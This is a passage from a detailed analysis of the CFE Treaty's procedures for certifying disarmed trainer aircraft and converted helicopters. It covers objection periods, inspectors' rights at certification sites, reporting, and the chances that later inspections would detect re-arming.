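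The two governments could settle the matter between themselves. The owner might remove the box, send a wiring diagram showing what it did, or invite the inspectors back to watch a mechanic trace its cables. The objector could then announce it was satisfied. Neither disarming protocol requires a new 30-day wait after that, so the trainers would presumably have left the count at once.

If the governments couldn't agree, the owner could take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group. If it asked on 27 April for an extra session, the session had to open within 15 days, by 12 May, under the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group* (Federation of American Scientists). The session could last no more than four weeks, so it would end by 9 June unless the Group decided otherwise.

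The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol* explains that the negotiators let any single state call an extra session because they expected compliance emergencies. They limited sessions to four weeks mainly to save money. The deadlines therefore ensured a quick meeting but not a decision. If the Group hadn't agreed by 9 June, the trainers would have stayed in the count, and the owner would have had to wait until the next session to try again.

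An objection on 25 April would have come a day too late. The trainers would already have been removed from the count, and the doubting state would have had to raise the matter in the Group as an ordinary compliance complaint. Because the Group decided by consensus, a deadlock over that complaint would have left the trainers out of the count, whereas a deadlock over an objection made in time would have kept them in.

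### Batches that nobody inspected

A batch was accepted if no state objected, whether inspectors had spent two days examining it or had never visited. If a certification had needed a visit to become final, other states could have kept an owner's aircraft in the count by not sending inspectors. They could also have plausibly cited the cost, since the inspecting state had to pay for its team's travel to and from the point of entry.

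The rule also let a state concentrate its inspections where it had doubts. An air force that had already certified several batches without trouble might not have needed another visit for its next 12 trainers. A state that did not send inspectors kept its right to object. The inspecting state could forward its report to others and normally made it available to the Joint Consultative Group, so governments that had sent nobody could still read about an unexplained box before the 30 days ended.

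The main weakness was that the owner knew in advance whether inspectors were coming. Inspectors had to arrive by 6 p.m. on 15 March and give at least 96 hours' notice, so they had to announce a visit by 6 p.m. on 11 March. An owner that had heard nothing by then could be confident that no inspectors would see its aircraft on 16 March. A dishonest owner could have left all 12 trainers armed, pretended to certify them, and sent a completion notice with 12 genuine serial numbers.

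The owner would have been taking some risk. If another state had announced a visit at the last minute, the owner would have had about four and a half days to disarm 12 aircraft before the certification began, or else postpone it and explain why. Later inspections could also have exposed the fraud, because inspectors at other sites had the right to look inside certified trainers. But the paperwork would have looked perfect during the 30 days, so a state that had skipped the visit would have had little basis for an objection, and the protocols gave it no right to demand a certification inspection once the certification was over. It could have objected anyway and offered to withdraw the objection in return for a look inside, but that would have been a fairly aggressive use of the procedure.

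A state with many trainers might also have overloaded the inspectors without meaning to. If it certified aircraft in batches of 12, starting each batch when the last had left the count, it would have finished only about 22 batches in 40 months. That is 264 aircraft, less than half of the 550 it could remove. To remove all 550, it had to certify larger batches or run several at once. The treaty let states destroy and convert equipment at no more than ten reduction sites at a time, but certification sites were not reduction sites, so that limit doesn't seem to have applied to them.

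A batch was probably more likely to go uninspected because each government assumed another would go than because there were too few inspectors. Each state could list up to 400 inspectors, and NATO alone had 16 members. The copies of the 96-hour notices only partly reduced this risk, because a government that waited to see whether its allies had sent a notice might have found out that they hadn't when it was too late to send its own.

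### What one objector could do

The rule on objections made it too easy to object. A state could do so without evidence, a visit to the site or the support of any other state. It only had to notify the others that it considered there was an ambiguity, and the protocols don't list what qualifies as one. The objection could concern anything in "the certification and reclassification process", which seems broad enough to cover a late notice or a wrong serial number as well as a suspicious box.

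The American commentary on the trainer protocol notes that a state could "unilaterally delay and even prevent" a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and not resolving it. The commentary on the helicopter protocol from the Federation of American Scientists makes the same point. Both add that the matter could go to the Joint Consultative Group for "possible resolution". However, the objector could block any decision there.

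A deadline would not easily have solved this, because the negotiators would also have had to decide whether the aircraft stayed in the count after the deadline. If a dispute ended after, say, 90 days and the aircraft left the count, an owner could have won by stalling, and an objector could have done the same if the aircraft stayed in the count for good. A panel of technical experts with the power to decide might have worked better, but it would have let outsiders overrule governments on a military question. The treaty's rule favours caution by keeping an aircraft in the count as long as there is doubt about it.

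The effect of an objection depended on its timing. The air force could keep flying the disputed trainers in the meantime, but they still counted toward the state's ceiling on combat aircraft. In 1993 this would have been a nuisance, because the state had years left to make its reductions, but an objection still unresolved in October 1995 could have left it above its limit when the reduction period ended. To avoid that, the state could destroy other combat aircraft or reduce the disputed trainers by the ordinary methods, such as cutting them up. This gave an objector some bargaining power, especially against a state that had left its certifications until the end.

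States also had reasons not to abuse the right to object. Every other State Party received the objection and knew who had sent it. An objection could also provoke retaliation. NATO had put no trainers on the list, so an eastern state that felt cheated over its MiG-21Us couldn't hold up NATO trainers in return, but it could have objected to Western helicopters. France, for example, had more attack helicopters than its share and might have wanted to convert some of them.

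### What the Joint Consultative Group did with objections

Little information on this is public, because the Group's proceedings were confidential and could be made public only by consensus. A state that had raised a weak objection, or an owner that had given an embarrassing answer, could therefore keep the details secret.

The best indirect evidence is the final document of the 1996 review conference, which the parties adopted about six months after the 40-month period ended. By then they had carried out more than 2,500 inspections and reduced more than 58,000 pieces of equipment. The document lists 15 practical problems for the Group to work on, including the rules on photography, the equipment inspectors could use, the financing of inspections and the forms for treaty notices. Neither this list nor the separate list of agreed interpretations mentions the 30-day objection period or ambiguities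 in certifications.

If objections had regularly blocked certifications, the parties would probably have put the subject on one of those lists, which included items as minor as an agreement to exchange lists of public holidays. So the objection rule was probably not a major source of trouble during the reductions. It is unclear whether states rarely objected or settled their objections quietly, and a few serious disputes could easily have gone unmentioned in a document of this kind.

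The arrangement also depended on states attending the Group's meetings. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and announced in 2015 that it would stop going to the meetings, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). The period for reclassifying trainers was long over by then, but the helicopter protocol had no closing date. After 2015, a state with a doubt about a Russian helicopter could no longer expect to resolve it with Russian representatives in the Group.

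## What inspectors could do at the certification site

In the example of the 12 MiG-21U trainers, the inspectors land at noon on 15 March. The owner's escort team meets them at the airport and may stay with them until they leave the country. From their arrival, the visit follows the inspection protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists). Some of its general rules cover all four kinds of inspection, but others cover only declared site and challenge inspections, so they don't apply when these inspectors examine the aircraft.

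### Arrival and the equipment check

One government led each team, which could have up to nine inspectors. According to the American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, anyone on any state's accepted list of inspectors could join any other state's team. An American-led team inspecting MiG-21Us could therefore have included a German who knew the type from the aircraft Germany took over in 1990.

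Any state could demand that another remove a name from its list of inspectors, and the other state had to comply. States could propose new names only once every six months. The state that owned the aircraft could have used such a demand to keep out a specialist it was worried about, although doing so might have aroused suspicion.

Before the team left the airport, the escorts examined its equipment while the inspectors watched. The protocol allowed inspectors to bring flashlights, tape measures, binoculars, still and video cameras, dictaphones, laptops, magnetic compasses and portable passive night-vision devices. They could also bring any documents they needed, which would have included the owner's photographs and diagrams. If the escorts thought an item could do something inconsistent with the inspection rules, they could impound it until the team went home. According to the American commentary,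 escorts could reject unlisted equipment for any reason. To reject binoculars, however, they had to establish that they could do something ordinary binoculars couldn't.

The same equipment list applied to every kind of inspection, and it suited counting tanks better than examining an aircraft's wiring. It left out electrical test meters and borescopes. A test meter can show in seconds whether a wire still connects two points, and a borescope is a thin viewing tube for seeing inside closed spaces. Inspectors needed the owner's approval even to use a mirror on a stick.

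The escorts then took the team to the airfield by a route the owner chose. The owner also provided meals, lodging and a place to write the report. USAFE-AFAFRICA's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (2020), a US Air Force instruction for American bases in Europe, gives some idea of the routine. It covers only declared site and challenge inspections, but escorts would have had much the same job at a certification. Each base must have at least nine trained local escorts available, and it gives the inspectors a lockable room with the telephones and computers removed. Inspectors may not use their own mobile phones. A group photograph is taken before the inspection starts, and the team's chief receives a framed copy.

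### Two days with the aircraft

The inspectors had two days at the site, which the owner could agree to extend, and could split into up to three groups. If each group worked eight hours a day, they had 48 hours between them, or four hours for each of the 12 trainers. That was probably enough to go through two cockpits with a set of photographs. With 60 trainers, they would have had 48 minutes for each, and would probably have examined a few closely and glanced at the rest.

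A second inspection elsewhere in the country could reduce this further. When two teams were inspecting at once, only one could split into three groups, and the other was limited to two. (On Soviet territory, this rule applied separately in each military district.) Two groups would have had 32 hours, or 2 hours and 40 minutes for each of the 12 trainers.

Certification inspectors had few rights over the rest of the airfield. Inspectors at a declared site could enter any building where the owner routinely kept treaty equipment, except hardened aircraft shelters, and at large sites they could ask to fly over in a helicopter the owner provided. According to the American commentary, neither right applied at a certification. The certification inspectors therefore couldn't insist on seeing a storeroom next to the hangar, where mechanics might have put the weapon panels. The owner could legally keep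 the panels, so finding them would not have proved a violation, but a shelf of labelled panels would have suggested how quickly the owner could reinstall them.

### Three powers over each aircraft

In most inspections, inspectors could examine weapons only enough to confirm their number and type by sight. With look-alike armoured vehicles such as the exempt MT-LB, they could have the doors opened but had to look in from outside. At a certification, they could climb inside, and they could also do so when they later came across certified aircraft at air bases.

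Inspectors could enter the cockpit and interior of every trainer or helicopter in the batch and read the manufacturer's serial number, and the owner could not refuse. The protocol limited them to a visual inspection, so they had no right to take equipment apart or work the controls. Another rule forbade them to do anything that affected safe operation.

Inspectors could also have the escorts open panels, and again the request could not be refused. This power was essential because much of an aircraft's electronic equipment is behind panels, and a blank plate in the cockpit looks the same whether the space behind it is empty or contains a working weapon-control unit.

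Inspectors had the right to see behind a panel only where the owner had removed components and wiring. If a dishonest owner had left a unit in the aircraft and off its list, the escorts could argue that the panel over that unit should stay shut because nothing had been removed from there.

The wording fits aircraft that never had weapons even less well. Nobody had removed anything from them, so under a literal reading inspectors could not have had any panels opened. The negotiators can hardly have intended this, because they required the owner to supply photographs of an armed version so that inspectors would know where to look. If an owner had insisted on the literal reading, other states would have had good reason to object to the certification.

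When inspecting a helicopter, inspectors could ask to watch the owner switch on any component of a weapon system, but the owner could refuse. A converted helicopter still had working controls for its guns and rockets, and an inspector might not have been able to tell by looking whether those controls could also fire a guided missile. Seeing them switched on might have helped. Inspectors could not make this request for trainer aircraft, which should have had no weapon components left to switch on.

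The owner could have had honest reasons to refuse a demonstration, since powering up a weapon system can be dangerous and can reveal how it works. But the inspectors had no right to insist on one, and without it they could see what a component looked like but not find out what it did. A refusal proved nothing by itself, although the inspectors' government could cite it when raising a doubt about the helicopter.

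### Confirming the aircraft's identity

The inspectors arrived with the serial numbers from the owner's advance notice and compared them with the numbers in the aircraft. Their report listed the numbers they had recorded, and other states could later compare that list with the owner's completion notice.

This check was stronger for helicopters because the helicopter protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists) required a number stamped into the airframe. An owner could not move that number to another helicopter without cutting into a structural part.

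The trainer protocol has no such rule and doesn't specify where the number should be. If the manufacturer had put it on a small metal plate, a mechanic could have unscrewed the plate. A dishonest owner could then have shown the same 12 disarmed trainers twice, the second time with plates from 12 armed ones. Inspectors might have recognised the aircraft from dents and repairs noted on the first visit, but only if the same people came back or the first team had passed on good notes. A numbered seal on each trainer would have been much more reliable. The protocol gave inspectors the right to put their own marks on equipment at a reduction site, but not at a certification.

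### Seeing the result but not the work

According to the American commentary, states could not inspect the disarming of a trainer, but could confirm afterwards that the owner had done it properly. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* gives the same explanation for helicopters. In a reduction inspection, by contrast, inspectors could watch almost everything.

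| | Certification inspection | Reduction inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could see | The finished aircraft or helicopter | The equipment before, during and after the work |
| Time at the site | Up to two days | The whole reporting period of 30 to 90 days, plus three days |
| Identity | Compare serial numbers with the notice | Record serial numbers or add their own marks, then check them afterwards |
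| Owner's records at the site | None required | A register of serial numbers, with start and finish dates for each item |
| Parts afterwards | No right to see the removed parts | The main reduced parts stay available for at least three days after the period |

The one exception was the conversion of tanks or armoured vehicles into civilian machines. Inspectors who came to confirm the final conversion saw only the finished vehicles, and the state did not have to accept more than ten such visits a year.

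In practice, inspectors rarely used their right to watch a whole reduction. Harahan and Kuhn (1996), in *On-site inspections under the CFE treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency's work, call staying throughout impractical and an unnecessary expense. A team typically came at the start, recorded serial numbers or marked the equipment, and perhaps watched a crew reduce one or two items. The same team or another came at the end to check the numbers or marks on the remains. The inspectors were interested in the result and left questions of technique to the diplomats.

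The lack of a visit before the disarming was a more serious loss than being unable to watch the disarming itself, which probably mattered less than it seems. If inspectors had seen each trainer while it was still armed, they could have marked it, photographed its control panels themselves, and compared it with the finished aircraft. At a certification, they relied on the owner for information about the armed aircraft.

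The rules on what the owner had to present also differed. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, a state destroying a combat aircraft or attack helicopter had to bring the complete fuselage to the site, including the area where a helicopter's transmission was mounted. It could keep parts the rules didn't cover, such as sights and bomb racks. This did little harm because the aircraft no longer existed, but a certified trainer was still flying, and its owner could have put such parts back.

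The commentaries don't explain why the negotiators gave inspectors less access to disarming than to destruction. One likely reason is that mechanics could disarm the aircraft in an ordinary repair workshop, where foreign inspectors would have seen a lot of other military equipment. States may also have thought it was enough for inspectors to look inside the aircraft afterwards.

### A cut cable behind a panel

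One example shows how much an inspector could establish by looking inside an aircraft. On 16 March, an inspector climbs into the front cockpit of a MiG-21U, checks the serial number against the notice, and takes out the technical package. A photograph taken before the disarming shows a grey box on a bracket behind a side panel, and one taken afterwards shows the bracket empty. The diagram identifies the box as a weapon-control unit that connects the firing button to the racks under the wings.

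The inspector asks an escort to remove the panel. Behind it are the empty bracket and four cables, each with a gap of about 15 centimetres where a section is missing.

The inspection proves that the box is not in that place on that day, and that none of the four cables can carry a signal across the gap. It also shows that this trainer matches the photograph of the finished work. This is useful because the owner had to send only one set of photographs for the whole model, so the mechanics could have done the job properly on the photographed aircraft and skipped it on others.

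Seeing the four cut cables doesn't prove that they belonged to the weapon system. The owner had to supply only a basic block diagram, which shows that the button connects to the control unit and the control unit to the racks. The diagram didn't have to show the colour, number or route of each cable, so a dishonest owner could have cut four spare cables and left the real ones in the bundle beside them. The inspector can look for clues, such as labels on the cables or the number of sockets on the box in the first photograph, but the owner could have anticipated those.

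A new cable might also run under the cockpit floor, behind a panel that the inspectors have no clear right to open, to a second control unit that isn't in the diagram. A general look at the wiring would probably miss it. Even accidental faults are hard to find this way. *Inspectability of EWIS*, an article from the aircraft wiring company Lectromec, quotes civil aviation guidance that calls for a detailed inspection where a general visual one can't reliably detect wiring problems.

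The inspector should also ask why the cables are still there, since the trainer protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists) allowed cutting them only where removing them was impracticable. The escort might answer that the cables run through a sealed part of the wing. This may well be true, but the inspector can't check it without taking the wing apart.

In a helicopter, the same four cut cables could be evidence of a violation. If they had served a missile sight, the owner had not met the requirement, because cutting guided-weapon wiring was not enough in helicopters. There was no violation if they had served a gun, since the owner could have left them intact.

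Inspectors needed the owner's approval to use a test meter, which could show whether a circuit remained between the firing button and the rack under the wing. They also had no right to ask for a demonstration on a trainer.

Still, cheating on this scale would have been difficult, because a hidden circuit is no use without a rack, and a rack under a wing is hard to hide. If inspectors saw that the racks were gone and the fittings no longer worked, a surviving cable was much less worrying. A visual check could therefore provide good evidence that a trainer was unarmed when inspected, but weaker evidence that the owner had permanently disabled every circuit.

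### Covers, photographs and measurements

According to the American commentary, slightly more than half of the general rules applied to all four kinds of inspection. Those most likely to matter at a certification are below.

| General rule | Did it apply at a certification? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors may enter buildings that hold treaty equipment | No |
| Inspectors may examine equipment only to confirm its number and type | No |
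| The owner may cover sensitive items | Yes, unless this conflicts with another rule |
| Inspectors may photograph equipment to record its presence | Yes, with restrictions |
| Inspectors may take measurements to settle a doubt | Yes |
| Escorts must answer questions about unclear facts | Yes |

The rule on covering, or "shrouding", sensitive items is the hardest to apply. The American commentary on it is inconsistent. It first describes a block of rules, including this one, as applying only to declared site and challenge inspections. It then notes that the text of the shrouding rule has no such restriction, and concludes that the owner could cover items at a certification too, if this didn't conflict with the rest of the treaty.

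On that reading, an owner could not have covered the space where a weapon panel had been, because inspectors had an unconditional right to see it. The owner might have been able to cover a secret radio with a cloth, but inspectors also had the right to look around the whole cockpit, and they could not have known that the cloth hid a radio. The escorts would have been wiser to let them see the outside of the radio.

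A related rule let escorts keep inspectors out of any container that measured less than two metres in any dimension. This works well when inspectors are looking for tanks, since almost none of the weapons limited by the treaty would fit inside. But most of the components that owners had to remove from trainers would fit, so an owner using this rule at a certification could have kept inspectors from seeing much of what they had come to check. Both the commentary's general statement and the inspectors' right to look inside without refusal rule out using it at certifications.

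The photography rules applied and were fairly restrictive. Inspectors had to tell the escorts in advance if they planned to take photographs, and could use only 35-millimetre and instant-print still cameras. They had a general right to take photographs to record the presence of equipment, which covers a picture of a trainer on the runway more clearly than a close-up of its wiring. They also needed the escorts' approval to photograph inside most buildings, so an owner that parked the 12 trainers in a hangar could have refused routine photographs.

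If inspectors had a doubt that the escorts could not resolve, they could photograph the item with an instant camera, even inside a building, and attach the print to their report before they left. But the escorts could forbid photographs of a "sensitive point", and the protocol lets the owner apply that label to any equipment, structure or location. An owner could therefore have labelled a suspicious box as sensitive and kept it out of the photographs. The inspectors could still have looked at the box and described it in writing, but other governments would have had only that description to rely on during the 30 days for objections.

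Photography caused friction from the start. Harahan and Kuhn describe a practice inspection in France where the escorts became much more aggressive on the second day. The escorts tried to limit the Americans' access and photography but stayed within the rules.

Measurements were less contentious, because one person from each side had to confirm the result on the spot before it went into the report. An inspector could have measured the gap in a cable or the spacing of bolt holes on a hardpoint. But the disarming protocols set no minimum gap, so a gap of 15 centimetres, for example, was neither a pass nor a fail. Measuring was more useful for comparisons, such as checking whether a component shown in the photographs would still fit its old bracket.

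If something remained unclear, the escorts had to clarify it promptly. The treaty sets no standard for what counts as a clarification, and according to the American commentary, the duty falls well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An escort could have met it by saying that a component was part of the navigation system, even if the inspectors were not convinced.

### What went into the report

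The inspectors' written report had to include:

- the certification site
- the dates the team was there
- the number and model of the aircraft or helicopters whose certification it observed
- any serial numbers it recorded

The inspection report also had to include any measurements and unresolved doubts. For a reduction, it had to describe the procedures used and, if the inspectors had stayed for the whole period, give the dates the work started and finished.

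The inspection team leader signed the report. The escorts had an hour to comment and countersigned the report within that time. The escort team leader acknowledged receiving it, which did not commit the owner to agreeing with it. Each side kept a copy.

The protocol required the inspection report to be factual and to follow a standard format, but did not require a finding on whether the owner had disarmed the aircraft properly. The inspectors' government made that judgement when it decided whether to object.

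The report also did not have to list the panels the escorts had opened or the places the inspectors had compared with the photographs. Another government could learn from it that a team had recorded 12 serial numbers over two days, but might not have been able to tell whether the inspectors had spent ten minutes or four hours on each trainer. Careful inspectors could have written more, and other governments had good reason to want that detail, since most would have had no inspectors at the site.

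Public disclosure of information from an inspection also required the inspecting state's express consent. The American commentary acknowledges that this looks odd, because the inspected state usually has more to lose, but says the rule was meant to let inspecting states share their results freely with other members of the treaty, especially within NATO. The inspected state relied on a separate provision, under which the parties were to work out in the Joint Consultative Group how to keep inspection information from being used for purposes outside the treaty.

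## Later checks that certified equipment stayed disarmed

A certification inspection lasted two days at most, but an air force could keep flying a certified trainer for many years. It could also legally keep the weapon panels and racks it had removed. To discourage countries from reinstalling them, the treaty required certified aircraft and helicopters to be reported in a yearly exchange of information and let inspectors look inside any they came across on later visits to bases.

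### What the owner reported each year

The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990) required every state to send the others, each 15 December, a list of its forces as of the coming 1 January. For each air regiment, independent squadron or similar unit, the list gave the name, the peacetime location with coordinates, and the number of aircraft and helicopters of each type. Besides the five limited categories, it separately listed reclassified trainers, combat support helicopters, and the Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters that did not count toward the limits.

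Units that held only uncounted equipment also had to appear on the list. If an air force had sent the 12 MiG-21Us from the earlier example to a flying school with no counted aircraft, other states would still have known where the MiG-21Us were. States were still reporting uncounted equipment decades later. For example, the UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) includes combat support helicopters and primary trainers alongside combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

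The yearly list gave totals by type but, unlike the certification notices, no serial numbers. If a regiment reported 12 certified MiG-21Us two years in a row, other states couldn't tell from the list whether they were the same 12 aircraft. To find out, they had to send inspectors to read the serial numbers and compare them with the old completion notice.

The list could also be out of date. When a unit's holdings in a limited category changed by 10 per cent or more, the state had to notify the others within five days, but this rule did not cover certified equipment. A state could therefore have moved 12 certified trainers from a flying school to a fighter regiment in January without telling anyone until December. The move would have been legal, but it would have made re-arming easier.

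Naval forces were another weak spot. States had to list land, air and air defence units that held only uncounted equipment, but in their other armed services they had to list only units that held limited equipment. A naval training squadron with only certified trainers might therefore not have been listed as a unit, although its airfield should have been listed under a separate rule on military airfields.

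### Looking inside again

Inspectors visiting a base could not normally climb inside weapons. Paragraphs 30 and 31 of the general rules in the inspection protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists) made an exception for disarmed equipment, allowing what the treaty calls "internal inspection" during both declared site and challenge inspections.

Under paragraph 31, an owner could not keep a trainer both closed to inspectors and out of the count of combat aircraft. If inspectors found one of the seven listed models and the escorts declared that it was certified as unarmed, the inspectors could enter the cockpit, read the serial number and have panels opened, as at a certification. If the escorts instead declared that it was an ordinary armed trainer, the inspectors had to stay outside, but the aircraft counted as a combat aircraft.

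Paragraph 30, on helicopters, covered more machines. Inspectors could look inside any helicopter that the escorts declared to be a combat support helicopter, if its type was or had ever been on the list of multi-purpose attack helicopters. This applied even if that particular helicopter had never carried guided weapons or gone through certification.

The wider rule was necessary because many combat support helicopters had never gone through certification. A state that owned Mi-8s without guided-weapon equipment could declare them as combat support helicopters from the start, without advance notice or a 30-day period for objections. Other states got their first chance to look inside and check the claim at a later inspection. The words "or has been" also kept a type open to inspection if the parties later took it off the list.

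| | Certified trainer | Helicopter declared as combat support |
|---|---|---|
| Which ones inspectors could enter | Only the listed models that the owner had certified | Any of a type ever listed as multi-purpose attack, certified or not |
| Enter and read the serial number | Yes, without refusal | Yes, without refusal |
| Have panels opened where parts had been | Yes, without refusal | Yes, without refusal |
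| Ask the owner to switch on a weapon component | No | Yes, but the owner could refuse |

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes the trainer rights in the last row differently in two places. Its discussion of the general rules gives inspectors the right to enter a certified trainer and have panels opened. Its discussion of certification adds the right to ask for a weapon component to be switched on.

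The treaty text supports the narrower version. Paragraph 31 refers to only two of the certification rules, on entry and panels. The rule on switching equipment on is in a separate paragraph that mentions only helicopters. The commentary was one government's explanation and could not give inspectors rights that the other parties had not agreed to. In practice the difference was small, since the owner could refuse the request anyway.

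The paragraph on switching things on covers helicopters "being certified or declared to have been recategorised", and an Mi-8 that was a combat support helicopter from the start fits neither description. But paragraph 30 applies that paragraph to every helicopter that paragraph 30 itself covers, so the better reading is that inspectors could ask about these Mi-8s too.

### The Mi-24s that did not count

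Later inspections mattered most for the Mi-24R and Mi-24K, because the Soviet Union could leave up to 100 of them out of its count without certifying them. The helicopter protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists) required only that they be equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or sampling. For these helicopters, it included no list of parts to remove, no technical package and no objection period, but it kept them in the yearly information exchange and open to internal inspection.

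Inspectors checked that a converted Mi-8 no longer had guided-weapon equipment, whereas for an exempt Mi-24, according to the American commentary, they checked that the helicopter still had the equipment for its stated job. If they had found a missile sight alongside working sampling gear in an exempt Mi-24, they would have had good reason to worry but no clear rule to cite, because the exception does not expressly forbid the sight.

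The wording of paragraph 30 is also muddled. It allows inspection of the Mi-24s that the escorts declare to be "limited" under the exception, although the exception was meant to free them from the limits. The commentary takes this to mean the exempt helicopters, which is surely right, since the helicopter protocol refers to paragraph 30 for inspecting them.

The exception was valuable to Moscow. According to figures in Koulik and Kokoski, the Soviet Union declared 1,481 attack helicopters in February 1991, only 19 below its national limit of 1,500. If it also had 100 exempt helicopters, counting them would have put it 81 over the limit.

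Inspections could not easily address NATO's fear that crews could quickly convert these helicopters back for attack. A team that visited every few years could confirm how a helicopter was equipped that day, but a conversion could begin as soon as the team left. The cap of 100, which was 5 per cent of the eastern group's ceiling on attack helicopters, gave better protection, and other states could check it by adding up the yearly lists. But the protocol did not require a permanent list of the exempt helicopters. An owner with 150 of them could presumably have chosen a different 100 to exempt each year, and inspectors at a base would have had to rely on their escorts to tell them which were exempt.

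### The chance of a visit

From the start of the residual period, each state had to accept inspections of up to 15 per cent of its objects of verification each year. If other states used the whole quota and chose at random, independently each year, a given base would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one visit in five years (1 − 0.85⁵).

This figure is somewhat too high, because each challenge inspection used up one declared site inspection. Challenge inspections could take up to 23 per cent of the quota. If other states made all of these challenge inspections, only about 11.6 per cent of the objects would have received a declared site inspection each year.

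| Period | Chance of at least one visit, no challenge inspections | Chance if states use every challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 12% |
| 2 years | 28% | 22% |
| 5 years | 56% | 46% |
| 10 years | 80% | 71% |

Inspectors who visit a base may also miss re-armed aircraft. Suppose that a base has 12 certified trainers, that the owner has re-armed three of them, and that the team has time to look inside only four, chosen at random. Of the 495 possible choices, 126 include none of the three, so the team has about a 75 per cent chance of entering at least one re-armed trainer. With the 15 per cent annual chance of a visit, the chance of detection is about 11 per cent a year, or 45 per cent over five years, assuming that inspectors always recognise a re-armed trainer once they are inside.

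A large base could contain several objects of verification, and a team inspecting one could go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged only to another. Inspectors could therefore have access to trainers parked in a shared area more often than the 15 per cent figure alone would indicate. If the base had two objects and inspectors chose each independently, the chance that a team would have access to the shared area was about 28 per cent a year.

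Koulik and Kokoski made a similar calculation for a different purpose. They wanted to know how likely inspectors were to find at least one violation anywhere in an alliance, whichever base it was at. If a fraction *p* of the objects are in violation and inspectors make *X* random visits, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ˣ. Their table includes these results:

| Random inspections | 1% of objects in violation | 10% in violation | 20% in violation |
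|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Random visits were a weak check on the re-arming of a few aircraft, but a fairly strong one once a programme spread across many bases. A state that re-armed trainers at one base ran a 15 per cent risk of a visit there each year. If it re-armed all 550 trainers that the treaty let it remove from its count, and kept about 40 at each of 14 bases, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of those bases within a year was about 90 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁴).

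Koulik and Kokoski had another reason for confidence, but it applies less well to trainers. The violation in their table is surplus equipment, and they argued that a state hiding a large surplus at only 1 per cent of its sites would have to crowd so many weapons into each one that other states would surely notice by other means. Re-arming a trainer adds no aircraft to the base, so the number on the runway still matches the yearly list, and inspectors have to look inside the aircraft to find the violation.

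Real inspectors could choose sites using intelligence instead of at random. A state with a tip about one airfield could send a team there at the next opportunity, which made the risk at that airfield much higher than 15 per cent. Koulik and Kokoski recommended combining both methods, since intelligence can be misleading and random visits reach bases that nobody suspects.

All these figures also hold only if the owner cooperated. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia considered the inspections too intrusive and tried to foil Western ones when it could, until its withdrawal ended them.

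### Airfields with no counted aircraft

The 15 per cent applied only to objects of verification, and some certified equipment could be at bases that were not objects. The inspection protocol defines a unit as an object only if it holds equipment limited by the treaty, and the commentary on the information exchange, published with the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*, confirms this. A certified trainer is no longer limited, so a flying school with 40 certified trainers and nothing else was on the yearly list but was not an object, and inspectors had no right to visit it as a declared site.

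The definition of a military airfield does not close this gap. A military airfield is a permanent military complex where at least six aircraft or helicopters "limited by the Treaty or subject to internal inspection" regularly fly. The flying school's runway qualifies because certified trainers are subject to internal inspection. But a military airfield is an object of verification only if limited equipment is permanently or routinely present there, and the school has none.

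The treaty text and the American commentary on the inspection protocol both require limited equipment to be present at an object of verification. One could argue, however, that the negotiators must have had a reason to mention aircraft subject to internal inspection. The American commentary on the information exchange lends this some support, because it describes all the airfields that states had to report as objects of verification, and these included airfields with only certified trainers.

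The phrase still has an effect under the stricter reading. Suppose that four counted fighters from a unit elsewhere routinely use an airfield along with eight certified trainers. The four fighters alone would not reach the minimum of six, but the 12 aircraft together do, and some of them are limited, so the airfield is an object. If every aircraft there were uncounted, the airfield would not be an object.

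Under the rule on training establishments, a flying school became an object only if it used at least 30 limited items, or more than 12 in a single category. Certified trainers did not count toward either number, so a school that used only certified trainers was not an object under this rule either.

Inspectors could visit the remaining airfields only by requesting a challenge inspection. They could name an area of up to 65 square kilometres and no more than 16 kilometres across, which is large enough for an airfield. The owner had two hours to accept or refuse. If it accepted, the team usually had to reach the area within nine hours and could stay for 24 hours. Inspectors had the same right to look inside certified trainers as at a declared site.

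If the owner refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited equipment. At an airfield with only certified trainers, the owner could easily do this by repeating that the trainers were disarmed and so not limited, which was the claim the inspectors wanted to check. It did not have to open any cockpits, so other states would have learned very little. The refusal did not use up any of the inspectors' quota, and they could name another area or a declared site instead, but they still would not have seen the trainers.

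States reorganised their forces in ways that removed objects of verification. Koulik and Kokoski report that the Soviet Union seemed to have taken all limited equipment out of its chemical, communications and control units, which eliminated 360 objects. At an inspection rate of 15 per cent of objects a year, those 360 would have added 54 inspections annually. The treaty allowed this, and the Soviet Union may have had reasons unrelated to inspections. An air force could have done much the same by keeping its certified trainers and its fighters at separate airfields.

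The gap was probably tolerable for trainers. To use it, an owner had to keep counted aircraft, along with their spare parts and mechanics, away from the airfield. A fighter regiment, where re-arming was easiest, was open to inspection. Helicopters posed a bigger problem, because a transport regiment could naturally consist only of combat support Mi-8s. These were also easier to re-arm than trainers, and the regiment's owner could refuse every request to visit.

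### Re-arming between visits

An owner had a good deal of time to re-arm its aircraft, even at a base open to inspection. With 15 per cent of objects inspected each year, a base could expect a visit about once every seven years. The owner also knew how many inspections remained in its quota. If it had received its full quota by October, it did not have to accept another declared site or challenge inspection until January. Inspecting states could prevent this gap by saving some visits for December, but only if they coordinated.

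When a team did come, the owner had little warning. The team named the base between one and 16 hours after landing, then normally had to arrive there within nine hours. That was probably too little time to disarm a squadron properly, but it was enough to fly the aircraft elsewhere.

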